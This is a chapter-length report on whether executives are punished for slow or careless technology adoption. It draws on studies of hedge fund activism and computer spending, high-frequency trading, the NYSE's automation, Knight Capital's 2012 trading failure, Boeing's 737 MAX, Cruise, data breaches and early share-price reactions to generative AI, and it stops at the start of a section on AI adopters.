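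These costs should partly protect an executive who is cautious about new technology, particularly while results are good and a dismissal would be hard to explain. But shareholders seem to object more to late and disorderly dismissals than to a change of leader. A board that thinks its chief executive is too slow can avoid most of the damage by preparing a successor and announcing a retirement well in advance.

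## Activist hedge funds and companies that had underinvested in computers, 1994 to 2021

An activist investor can hurry a board that would rather wait for a convenient moment to replace its chief executive. Activist hedge funds also provide the closest historical test of whether investors target companies that are slow to adopt technology, because economists have matched the funds' targets to US Census Bureau records of individual factories' computer spending. The targets' factories had been spending less on computers than others in their industries, and more than half of the gap closed within a year of the activist's arrival.

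### How a campaign runs

In the United States, a campaign usually begins when an investor passes 5% of a company's shares and files a public form, Schedule 13D, listing the investor's recent trades and reasons for buying. An investor who only wants to own the shares can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. *Governance by Persuasion* (Brav, Jiang and Li, 2022) covers 4,657 campaigns from 1994 to 2018, nearly all of which involved a Schedule 13D.

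In 47% of these campaigns, the fund said only that the shares were worth more than their price. About 36% concerned corporate governance, which could include removing the chief executive, and about 19% concerned business strategy. The classification has no separate category for complaints that a company was behind in technology, so it cannot show how common they were.

Activist hedge funds rarely start with a proxy contest. In about half of the campaigns, the fund did no more than talk to the board and managers. In 36% it made a formal proposal or criticized the company publicly, and in 23% it sought board seats without a contest. In 8% it threatened a proxy contest, and in 12% it went through with one.

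Many campaigns end in a settlement, in which the company typically gives the activist one or two board seats. If the company refuses to settle, the activist can start a proxy contest, which can be expensive. In 2017 the fund Trian and the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble together spent an estimated $60 million or more on one contest.

Challengers win at least one seat in close to half of proxy contests, but they depend on support from the largest fund managers. In contests from 2007 to 2017, no challenger won without the support of BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street. A challenger with enough support can win with a small stake. In 2021, a new fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning 0.02% of the shares.

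The median activist cut its stake below the disclosure threshold, or otherwise ended the campaign, after 262 days, and the average was 532 days. Computers took five to seven years to make their full contribution to productivity, so an activist who made a company buy them would usually have sold before then, and would profit only if other investors had already raised the share price in anticipation.

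Activists can also lose heavily when a company changes too fast. Pershing Square lost nearly $500 million on J.C. Penney between 2010 and 2014, a period that included Ron Johnson's failed overhaul of the stores.

### Share prices and chief executives' jobs

In 2008 Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas published an influential study of campaigns from 2001 to 2006. The targets' shares earned an average abnormal return of 7 to 8% over about forty days around the filing. In the larger sample in *Governance by Persuasion*, the average was 4.8%, but only 2.1% when weighted by company size. The smallest third of targets gained 9.2%.

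Investors may have expected someone to buy the company. Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor found in 2009 that the gains came almost entirely from targets that other companies later acquired. Targets that stayed independent had abnormal returns indistinguishable from zero. A rise in the share price is therefore weak evidence that investors disapproved of how the chief executive ran the company, let alone of slow technology adoption.

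The 2008 study also found that chief executive turnover at targets was no higher than at similar companies in the year before the campaign, but "12.4 percent" higher a year afterward. Brav and colleagues presumably mean percentage points, because they also say that turnover nearly doubled. The figure excludes executives who lost their jobs when the company was sold or liquidated, so it probably understates the risk to chief executives.

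Activists can influence a chief executive's departure without demanding it. Settlements with activists generally do not require a company to replace its chief executive, but turnover rises after them and becomes more sensitive to performance. A study by Thomas Keusch found that activists also influenced 24% of 700 chief executive appointments made during campaigns, for example by proposing candidates or by joining the board before the appointment.

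Executives take the threat of a proxy contest seriously. When one was likely, chief executives became much less inclined to sell the shares they got by exercising options and more inclined to keep them, which gave them more votes.

### What the targets spent on computers

The best evidence on technology comes from *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* by Brav, Jiang and Kim (2011), published in a journal in 2015. They began with 1,987 campaigns from 1994 to 2007 and could match 368 of them to factories in the Census Bureau's records. Nearly 70% of the targets were outside manufacturing. Studying factories lets researchers keep following them even after a company sells them or leaves the stock market.

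The study measured how much each factory produced compared with what its inputs would predict, using a separate regression for each industry and year:

ln(output) = a + b × ln(capital) + c × ln(labor) + d × ln(materials) + productivity

The last term, productivity, is the part of output that the inputs do not explain. A factory with a productivity of 0.05 makes about 5% more than a typical factory in its industry would with the same capital, labor and materials.

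Productivity at the targets' factories fell in the three years before the activist arrived and recovered in the three years after. In the simplest comparison, the recovery meant about 4% more output from the same inputs, or 11.8% of a standard deviation (the usual spread between factories in an industry). But when Brav and colleagues compared each factory only with itself in other years, the gain fell to 5.2% of a standard deviation, which could have been chance.

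The Census Bureau recorded computer spending separately only from 2001, and the data end in 2009. The table below compares the targets' factories with others in the same industry and year over that period. The last column gives the study's logarithmic estimates as percentages.

| Years from the activist's arrival | Gap in computer spending, as a share of the factory's capital | Gap as a share of peers' computer spending |
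|---|---|---|
| **3 before** | −5.5% | −26% |
| **2 before** | −9.0% | −27% |
| **1 before** | −12.4% | −28% |
| **Year of arrival** | −15.0% | −25% |
| **1 after** | −6.3% | −14% |
| **2 after** | −5.6% | −16% |
| **3 after** | −4.9% | −18% |

On the first measure, the targets caught up by 8.7% of their capital in one year and 9.5% in two. Both estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning that changes this large would occur by chance up to one time in ten if there were no real effect. The three-year estimate was slightly larger but too imprecise to be significant even at that level.

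The gap in the first measure is also hard to believe. The average target factory had about $41 million in capital and $78 million in sales, so a gap of 15% of capital would mean spending $6 million a year less on computers than its peers, or about 8% of sales. A few factories with very little recorded capital may have inflated the ratio. The logarithmic measure is less sensitive to such factories. By that measure, targets spent about a quarter less than their peers before the activist came and about 15% less afterward, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

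Because the data cover a short window, the figures for before and after a campaign come partly from different companies. A company targeted in 1999 appears only after its campaign, and one targeted in 2007 has only two years of data afterward. The gap could also have narrowed because other factories cut their computer spending.

Even so, the targets were behind on both measures, and the gap in the year of arrival is the most reliable result in the first column. Activists might have seen these companies as bargains if, as Hitt and colleagues argued, computers came with valuable training and reorganization that the targets lacked.

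### Productivity, wages and computers

If computers were behind the recovery, productivity should have risen most where computer spending did. Brav and colleagues split the targets' factories in half by how much their computer spending had increased. Productivity rose by 13.4% of a standard deviation over three years in the half with larger increases, compared with 4.5% in the other half. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Managers may also have sent new computers to factories that were already improving.

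The pattern was somewhat clearer when comparing industries. Output per hour of work rose 14.3% in the three years after an activist arrived in industries where computers made up a larger share of investment, compared with 4.8% in other industries. This difference narrowly fails the lenient test of statistical significance.

Workers received little of the gain. Across all the targets' factories, output per hour rose 8.4%. Hourly wages rose 1.1% and total hours fell by about 4%, but neither change was statistically significant. The average pay of office and other non-production staff fell 5%.

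Private equity firms, which buy whole companies, may have been better for workers' technical skills. Brav and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Ashwini Agrawal and Prasanna Tambe, who argue that companies under private equity ownership invested in IT and that their employees learned to use it. Those employees later stayed employed longer and earned more. The argument is about ordinary employees, so it doesn't show what happened to chief executives who had neglected computers before the buyout.

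### Whether slow adopters lost their jobs

The plant study shows that activists' targets spent less on computers, and the 2008 study shows that targets replaced more chief executives. Together, these findings don't establish that activists punished executives for neglecting computers. If activists were punishing slowness, targets that had lagged in computers should have lost more chief executives than targets that had kept up, but neither study compared turnover in the two groups.

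Weak results could explain both findings. The targets' productivity had been falling for three years, and such a company may cut its computer spending to save money. An activist that chose the company only for its low share price would then also have chosen one that was behind on computers. *Governance by Persuasion* found that activists favored companies with low valuations and poor recent share returns. Spending on research and development (R&D) did not predict which companies they chose, and the analysis did not include computers.

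Some boards had changed their chief executive before the activist arrived. In the year before a campaign, 13% of all targets in the plant study did so, compared with 9% of listed companies in general. Among the targets with factories in the Census data, the figure was 21%. These raw averages do not adjust for the targets' weaker performance, but they suggest that some of the executives responsible for the low computer spending had already left.

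### Whether activists caused the recovery

Targeting bias affects all of this research, because some of the companies activists choose would have improved anyway. Brav and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways.

They first found factories in the same industry whose productivity had fallen just as much but whose owners had not been targeted by activists. Those factories did not recover. This is good evidence that the targets' recovery was more than a natural rebound, although the two groups could have differed in ways that productivity does not capture.

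Another test compared hostile campaigns with the rest, because managers who openly resisted the activist were presumably not planning the same changes. Productivity rose by 15.2% of a standard deviation after hostile campaigns and 10.7% after others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, managers who fought to keep an activist off the board may still have been planning to modernize their factories.

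One test looked at hedge funds that already held a large passive stake in a company and switched their disclosure form from Schedule 13G to Schedule 13D without buying many more shares. The funds had already picked these companies, so their skill at picking could not explain what happened next. Over the three years after a switch, the company's return on assets (profit as a share of its assets) rose by 3.3 percentage points more than at companies where funds stayed passive. When Brav and colleagues also allowed for differences between industries, the estimate fell to 2.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Funds also choose when to switch, and may do so because they have learned something about the company's prospects.

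These tests make it more likely that activists improved productivity at the companies they chose. But Brav and colleagues did not repeat the tests for computer spending, so it is much less certain that activists caused the catch-up in computers.

### Less research and more patents

Activists appear to have a different effect on invention. In *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, Brav, Jiang and colleagues followed target companies' R&D spending and patents for five years after a campaign. The companies spent less on R&D but obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

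The companies seem to have concentrated on what they did best. The improvement came from companies that had held patents in many fields, and it was largest in the fields closest to their main expertise. They sold more of their patents outside that expertise, and inventors cited those patents more often under the new owners. Inventors who stayed were more productive than those at similar companies without an activist, and inventors who left became more productive at their new employers.

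The patent office usually takes two to three years to approve an application, so some patents that a company had applied for before the activist arrived were approved shortly before the campaign, and others shortly after. One test compared how share prices responded to the two groups of approvals. Prices rose by 0.31 to 0.45 percentage points more on the later ones, which is $3.1 million to $4.5 million per patent for a company worth $1 billion. Brav and colleagues think investors expected the company to make better use of its inventions once the activist was involved.

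Top executives who kept their jobs, and those newly hired, could expect to stay longer than before. An activist campaign may therefore be most dangerous for the chief executive in office when it begins, and may leave executives who keep their jobs freer to take risks.

Patents and R&D spending are poor measures of how soon a company adopts new technology. But the lower R&D spending shows that activists were not simply pressing companies to put more money into technology.

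### Baker's different answer

Andrew Baker, a legal scholar at Berkeley, doubts that activists improve companies' performance. In *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2021), he reexamined campaigns from 1994 to 2016 and found no evidence that they raised operating performance over the next five years. The targets also did not earn significantly higher long-term returns than similar companies. They paid more to shareholders, invested less and employed fewer people, even when they remained independent. Those that became more profitable also avoided more tax.

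Baker compares the problem to one in research on job training. People tend to enroll in training after an unusually bad spell, and many would have found better work without it. Economists who compare them with people who had no bad spell will credit the training with the whole recovery.

The same thing can happen with companies. Suppose a company's return on assets falls from 10% to 6%, an activist arrives, and it recovers to 9%. If we compare this company with one that stayed at 10% throughout, the activist seems to have added 3 percentage points. But if other companies that fell to 6% also recovered to 9% without an activist, the activist added nothing.

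Baker used a machine learning program to estimate each company's chance of attracting an activist from a large set of its characteristics. In the usual version of this method, a company without an activist then counts in the comparison according to the weight

weight = p / (1 − p)

where p is its estimated chance. A company with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25, about twelve times that of a company with a 2% chance, so the comparison relies mostly on companies that resemble the targets. Baker combined this with a model of how performance normally changes. Statisticians call such an estimate "doubly robust" because it remains valid if either of the two models is right.

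### Why the studies disagree

The plant study had already dealt with the simplest form of Baker's objection by matching factories on their earlier decline, but it matched on few other characteristics. A company can have the same fall in productivity as a target and still differ in its debts, share price or shareholders, any of which could affect its recovery.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. A factory can become more productive without raising its owner's profits, for example if the company has to lower its prices. And the plant study covered manufacturing up to 2009, while Baker's sample of campaigns was broader and ran nine years longer.

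Takeovers may explain some of the disagreement. About a quarter of targets disappeared from the standard database of company accounts within two years, mostly because another company bought them. In the plant study, factories owned by companies that disappeared early improved by 36.7% of a standard deviation, compared with 9.8% for the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, research based on company accounts will miss some of the largest improvements.

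The results also depend on how researchers average them. Baker cites work by Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure, who found that the positive long-term share returns came mainly from the smallest fifth of targets. When they weighted companies by value, the gain was indistinguishable from zero within three months.

Matching on more characteristics does not settle the dispute. In *Governance by Persuasion*, Brav and colleagues also matched targets to companies with a similar estimated chance of attracting an activist, and to companies whose results had deteriorated in the same way. They still found that the targets' return on assets was about 1 to 2 percentage points higher several years later. The disagreement depends on finer choices about which companies count as similar, so it is safest to treat the effect on profits as unproven.

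The two sides agree more about spending. Baker found that targets paid out more and invested less, and the research that Brav and colleagues review found the same among companies that merely seemed likely to attract an activist. This can be consistent with the plant study, because a company can buy more computers while investing less overall. But a chief executive who fears an activist therefore has at least as much reason to cut spending as to adopt a new technology sooner.

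### What directors risk in a contest

Directors have their own careers to protect when an activist targets their company. Fos and Tsoutsoura found that a proxy contest cost directors seats on other companies' boards. *Governance by Persuasion* describes a study by Ian Gow and colleagues that seems to contradict this. The study examined campaigns of all kinds from 2004 to 2012 and found that directors became nearly twice as likely to leave the targeted company, but did not lose their seats on other boards.

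The most likely explanation is that most campaigns never reach a contest. A director can leave quietly as part of a settlement, while a contest publicizes the accusations against the board and ends in a vote. If the contest itself damages directors' reputations, they have a personal reason to settle before one begins, even if they think the activist is wrong. A chief executive whose board supports a slow approach to technology could lose that support once an activist threatens to nominate rival directors.

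## Algorithmic trading and the price of failed automation, 2000 to 2024

A factory that buys computers a few years late can still catch up, as some of the activists' targets may have done. In electronic trading, a firm whose order arrives a few millionths of a second late may get nothing. To react to the market as fast as its rivals, a firm has to adopt each new generation of equipment as early as they do. If markets punish slow adopters anywhere, they should do so in trading. The industry has also had some very expensive automation failures, so it offers evidence on what executives risk by being careless as well as slow.

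### A race for a fixed prize

High-frequency trading firms use algorithms to buy and sell within fractions of a second. By the late 2000s they had taken over market making on most trading venues, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). A market maker continuously offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread.

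*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines two investments that track the same index of US shares: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moves, the other soon follows, and a fast trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one before the prices realign. In 2005 the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted only 7 milliseconds, but the typical profit had barely changed. Firms had spent heavily on faster connections, and they now had to be faster to earn the same profit.

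A simple example shows why they kept spending. Suppose two equally fast firms share opportunities worth $10 million a year, and either can spend $3 million a year on a faster connection. If only one does, it takes everything. The first firm's annual profit is then:

| | Rival keeps the old connection | Rival buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the old connection** | $5 million | $0 |
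| **Firm buys the faster one** | $7 million | $2 million |

Each firm does better by buying, whatever its rival does, so both buy and each earns $2 million instead of $5 million. In Alchian's race, slow runners were safe as long as everyone loafed, but here each firm gains by speeding up even if its rival does not.

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and execute them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that a tiny speed advantage would rarely matter. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the major exchanges had not adopted the idea.

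Matteo Aquilina and coauthors later used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, which showed who lost each race as well as who won. They found about one race per minute in each FTSE 100 share. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports that a typical race lasted five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second), that races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and that six firms accounted for most of the wins and losses. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) reports that the cost to other investors was about half a basis point, or $50 on a $1 million trade.

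### What the fastest firms earned

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, measured how much speed was worth to individual firms. They followed 16 high-frequency traders in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They estimated each firm's reaction time from cases in which another trader accepted the firm's standing offer and the firm then placed an aggressive order in the same stock.

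The fastest firm earned about 51,000 kronor a day in these stocks, and firms outside the top five earned about 11,000 ($6,500 and $1,400 at the exchange rate at the end of 2014). Earnings depended on a firm's speed rank. Once Baron and colleagues accounted for rank, reaction time in microseconds made no significant difference. The fastest firms earned more because they got to more of the trading opportunities, not because they made more on each krona they traded.

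Firms had to keep spending on speed to hold a good rank. The leader's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, so a firm that matched the leader in 2010 and never got faster would, by 2014, have taken about six times as long to react as the leader.

Fast firms might also have had better programmers or strategies. To separate speed from skill, the study looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers beside its own. Firms that rose in the speed ranking afterward improved their revenue more than firms that fell. Only three firms rose and four fell, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

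New entrants tended to be slower, earn less and leave the market sooner. But only about half of the 16 firms reacted nearly as fast as the fastest, and those outside the top five did not get faster over the five years. Some may have used their computers to analyze information instead of competing on speed. A slow firm could survive even in this market if it did something else well.

The study measured revenue and did not track executives. Many high-frequency trading firms were private and owned by their founders or partners. If such a firm fell behind, its leaders lost their own money, but no outside shareholders could demand their removal.

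### The New York Stock Exchange gives up its floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was the industry's best-known laggard. Its trading depended on specialists, firms that each ran the floor auction for particular shares and traded with their own money to keep prices orderly. The floor was still busy in the early 2000s, well after London and Paris had closed theirs (Beunza and Millo, 2015, *Blended Automation*).

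Regulation had protected the exchange from faster rivals by requiring other markets to respect its prices, even though the floor took seconds to act on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then adopted a rule that protected only prices available for immediate electronic trading, and in 2006 the exchange faced a mandate to automate. It automated mainly because the regulator had changed the rules, and there is little sign that shareholders or directors forced the decision.

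The New York Stock Exchange introduced its Hybrid Market at the end of 2006. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that the time needed to execute an order fell from ten seconds to less than one, and that prices became more efficient. But faster trading also made it more expensive to buy or sell immediately, because spreads widened as market makers faced a greater risk of trading with better-informed traders.

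The first attempt also failed to keep customers. SEC figures published in 2010 show that the exchange handled 79% of trading in its own listed shares in January 2005 and only 25% in October 2009. Beunza and Millo report that its share of trading stabilized after a 2008 redesign that left most trading to computers but kept people on the floor for the opening, the close and emergencies.

That caution proved useful on May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. Some large companies' shares briefly traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges without a floor had to cancel more than 15,000 trades, while the NYSE floor canceled none. Beunza and Millo credit its human traders, who could recognize that the prices made no sense. But the benefit lasted one afternoon, and the exchange had been losing customers to faster rivals for years.

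The specialist firms lost most of their business. LaBranche, one of the largest, sold its floor operation to Barclays in 2010 for $25 million. In July 2013 the trading firms Getco and Knight combined their floor units, which they said made them the largest of the exchange's designated market makers, the specialists' successors, with about 1,551 securities (GETCO and Knight Capital Group, 2013). Other firms cut their floor traders, and the exchange closed parts of the floor.

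The leaders fared better than the businesses. Michael LaBranche was still running his company when the investment bank Cowen bought what remained of it in 2011. Richard Grasso, who had led the exchange while it defended floor trading, resigned in September 2003 over his pay package of nearly $140 million, not his slowness to automate. John Thain, who began the automation, left in 2007 to run the investment bank Merrill Lynch. His successor, Duncan Niederauer, kept the job until after the Intercontinental Exchange, an electronic rival founded in 2000, bought the company in 2013.

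There is no known record of a board dismissing any of these executives for automating too slowly. The old system's decline hurt LaBranche's shareholders and the floor traders more clearly than it hurt the people who had run it.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Unlike the specialists, Thomas Joyce automated his firm's trading. When he became chief executive of Knight, a market maker in New Jersey, in 2002, its trading was entirely manual. By 2011, computers handled 95% of its market making and annual revenue had grown from $352 million to $1.4 billion, according to *Knight Capital CEO Thomas Joyce Puts Clients First*, a May 2012 profile in Institutional Investor. Three months after the profile appeared, a faulty software release nearly destroyed the company.

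The NYSE was about to open a new program for small investors' orders. The SEC approved it on July 3, 2012, and trading was to begin on August 1. Knight had to change the software in its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure through four steps:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
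2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody tested whether the old function still worked.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work.
4. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on the old function, which no longer knew when to stop.

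Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

The eighth server then began sending orders without end. Staff could see a huge position building up but did not know the cause and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there as well.

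In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

Knight lacked several ordinary controls. The router did not compare the orders it sent with those it had received. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Knight's main risk screen relied on a person to notice a problem, did not display the limits and was delayed when trading was heavy. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the failure.

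Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The old Power Peg code had done no harm for seven years. A manager who had delayed software releases to search for such faults would have had to justify a visible delay, probably without any savings to show for it.

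### What happened to Knight's chief executive

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the loss. The agency described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). It also criticized a certificate that Joyce had signed in March 2012. The rule required him to certify that Knight's controls complied, but the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error that Joyce had not noticed.

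Knight's shareholders lost far more. On August 6 the company sold $400 million of preferred shares to nine investors, including Jefferies, Blackstone and Getco. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that the investors could convert them into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. The ordinary shares had closed at $10.33 the day before the failure. The investors' stake came to more than 70% of the company.

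Joyce kept his job at first. He told Reuters that the new investors supported him and his team, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). He also chaired the board, which may have helped. But Knight's executive bonus plan paid nothing for 2012, and he forfeited a stock award.

In December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with Getco. WatersTechnology's *Getco Reveals Team for Life with Knight* reported that Getco's chief executive, Daniel Coleman, would run the combined company and Joyce would become executive chairman. The merger closed on July 1, 2013, and Joyce resigned two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

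Joyce's departure is hard to classify as a dismissal. He was in his late fifties and gave up the top job after a disaster, which suggests he was forced out. But Parrino's rules would not count the departure as forced if the executive stayed on as chairman, and Joyce did so for two days. The new owners might also have chosen their own chief executive if the software had not failed, although Knight would probably not have been for sale at that price.

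Whatever the nature of Joyce's departure, it did not ruin him. He was paid $7.9 million for 2013, according to McCrank's *KCG paid chief executive Coleman $10.4 million for 2013*. In February 2014, Flanagan's *Lifetime Achievement* praised his response to the crisis and noted that technical problems affected everyone in electronic markets.

Coleman ended up running the larger merged company even though Getco's profits had fallen 90% in 2012 as trading volumes and volatility declined. This may be simply because Getco was the buyer. Still, an industry-wide slump did less visible damage to his career than 45 minutes of bad trading did to Joyce's.

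### Boeing and Cruise

When failed automation kills or injures people, the chief executive can lose their job even if the company can absorb the financial loss. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example, and it was also a response to a faster rival. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010 and quickly won large orders. In 2011 Boeing gave up the idea of an entirely new aircraft and decided to put bigger engines on its existing 737, which would be quicker and cheaper.

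The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Bad sensor data triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide.

Boeing's board kept Dennis Muilenburg as chief executive after both crashes. It took away his role as chairman in October 2019 and removed him as chief executive in December, a week after Boeing announced that it would suspend production of the plane. By then he had repeatedly given dates for the aircraft's return that proved too optimistic, and relations with the US regulator had soured, so the board may have been punishing him for how he managed the crisis as much as for the software. He received no severance and forfeited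 some stock, but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. Shareholders later sued the directors over their oversight of safety.

Jim McNerney, who approved the MAX in 2011, retired as chief executive in 2015, before the plane had carried a passenger. Muilenburg was responsible for much of its development and certification, but McNerney made the original decision to match Airbus quickly. An executive who takes a risk to keep up with a rival may have left before anything goes wrong.

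At Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, the penalty came much faster. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the whole incident. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on November 19.

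Vogt resigned seven weeks after the accident, but the accident was probably not the only reason. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise dismissed nine senior employees in December and cut about a quarter of its staff. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, kept her job, though GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Vogt founded a home robotics company in 2024 and raised $150 million for it from investors.

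### Executives after data breaches

A few dramatic cases cannot show how often boards punish executives for careless use of technology. Data breaches are better evidence because many companies have had one, so researchers can compare them with companies that have not.

*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Shinichi Kamiya and coauthors, 2021) studied attacks on listed US companies. Shareholders lost significantly when attackers took customers' financial information, and much less otherwise. Boards responded by cutting chief executives' bonuses and focusing more on risk, but the study did not find that chief executives became more likely to leave.

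Technology executives seem to be at greater risk of losing their jobs than chief executives. Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng (2019), in *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, found that chief information officers were about 72% more likely to leave after breaches caused by deficient systems. They found no such increase after breaches caused by crime or human error. Boards therefore seem to consider the cause of a breach, and to hold the responsible specialist to account before the chief executive.

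Someone who knew only the two best-known cases would greatly overestimate how much a data breach threatens a chief executive's job. Richard Smith retired as chief executive of the credit bureau Equifax in September 2017, 19 days after the company revealed that hackers had taken data on more than 140 million people. Gregg Steinhafel left the retailer Target in May 2014, about five months after a breach involving 40 million payment cards, though Target was also losing heavily on its expansion into Canada.

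Breaches are an imperfect guide to the risks of automation. A hacker causes the damage, so a board can see the company as partly a victim, which would have been difficult at Knight. Breaches can also result from slow modernization, as at Equifax, where the attackers entered through an old system with a known flaw that the company had not fixed.

### Why failure is easier to punish than slowness

Knight, Boeing and Cruise are famous because their failures were spectacular and their leaders left, but it is easy to find failures after which the chief executive stayed. In March 2012, a software error at the exchange operator BATS wrecked the company's share offering on its own exchange. The board removed Joe Ratterman as chairman but kept him as chief executive. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines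 and hospitals. CrowdStrike's founder, George Kurtz, remained chief executive through the following year. All five cases are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures lead to punishment.

Each of these failures happened on a specific date. After Knight's software failed on August 1, 2012, anyone could ask who had installed it and who should have checked it, and the SEC traced the failure to a single server. No regulator investigates why an exchange took ten seconds to fill an order. Slow adoption shows up only in weak results, and a board can replace an executive for those without mentioning technology. This may be part of the reason so few dismissals for slowness are recorded.

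Executives may have more reason to fear moving slowly than automating carelessly, even if a disaster would certainly get them fired. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careless automation carries a 1% chance each year of such a disaster, while moving slowly adds two percentage points a year to the risk of dismissal for weak results. Over five years, the chance of dismissal would be about 5% from carelessness and about 10% from slowness. A chief executive who cared only about keeping the job would hurry, even if the disaster would cost shareholders far more than the delay. No known study has estimated both risks for the same technology.

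Slow adoption can also occasionally cause a failure with a clear date. In December 2022 a winter storm overwhelmed the outdated software that Southwest Airlines used to assign its crews, and the airline canceled more than 16,000 flights. Bob Jordan, who had become chief executive that February, kept his job. In June 2024 the activist fund Elliott called for new leadership, citing old technology, a falling share price and weak profits. A settlement that October gave Elliott's candidates five board seats and left Jordan in place. Gary Kelly, who had run the airline from 2004 to 2022, gave up the chairmanship earlier than he had planned.

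## Generative AI: share prices, chief executive departures and activist campaigns, 2022 to 2026

When Elliott complained about Southwest's old technology, most large companies were deciding what to do about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or computer code. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which made such systems famous, on November 30, 2022, and investors had begun to reprice companies within days. By 2026 some departing chief executives were citing AI as a reason to leave, and activist funds were telling companies to adopt it faster.

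Economists have studied the share prices carefully, but most of the evidence on departures and campaigns comes from the press and from firms that advise companies.

### Share prices after ChatGPT

Investors first had to work out which companies AI might affect. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how much of each company's work AI could speed up. They had a language model rate 19,265 job tasks on whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each one took. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, then used millions of public employee profiles to work out which occupations each company employed. By this measure, a company that employs mostly analysts and programmers is much more exposed than one that employs mostly bricklayers.

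Eisfeldt and colleagues then compared the share returns of the most exposed fifth of companies with those of the least exposed fifth. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed companies returned about 5 percentage points more. By the end of March 2023 the gap was over 9 points, according to an early version of the paper. They found a similar gap in the first two weeks between companies in the same industry, so differences between industries, such as software companies doing better than builders, don't fully explain the result.

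Investors were betting on which companies stood to gain from ChatGPT. They could not have been rewarding adoption, because no company could have reorganized its work around ChatGPT in two weeks. Later data on hiring and profits suggest the gains came partly from replacing workers. Exposure did not help in every industry. Finance and transportation companies lost value overall, and in real estate the more exposed companies did worse than the less exposed ones, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to displace them.

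In *A trillion dollars race*, Pietrzak looked instead at companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023. Technology companies consistently gained, while financial and energy companies faced greater risks. A mention in a filing is a poor measure of adoption, because a company can mention ChatGPT as a threat.

Investors were still reacting to AI exposure several years later. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measured exposure by how closely a company's shares moved with a portfolio that tracks AI. When leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released major new models, the most exposed companies' abnormal returns were about 3.5 percentage points higher than those of the least exposed over the period from five days before the release to ten days after. Part of the gap opened before the release, so some investors probably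 anticipated the news.

A company can score highly on this second measure without using any AI itself if investors think its fortunes depend on the technology. A chief executive cannot quickly change either measure of exposure. To find out whether investors reward executives for moving fast, researchers have to measure what companies have done with AI.

### Whether faster adopters are worth more

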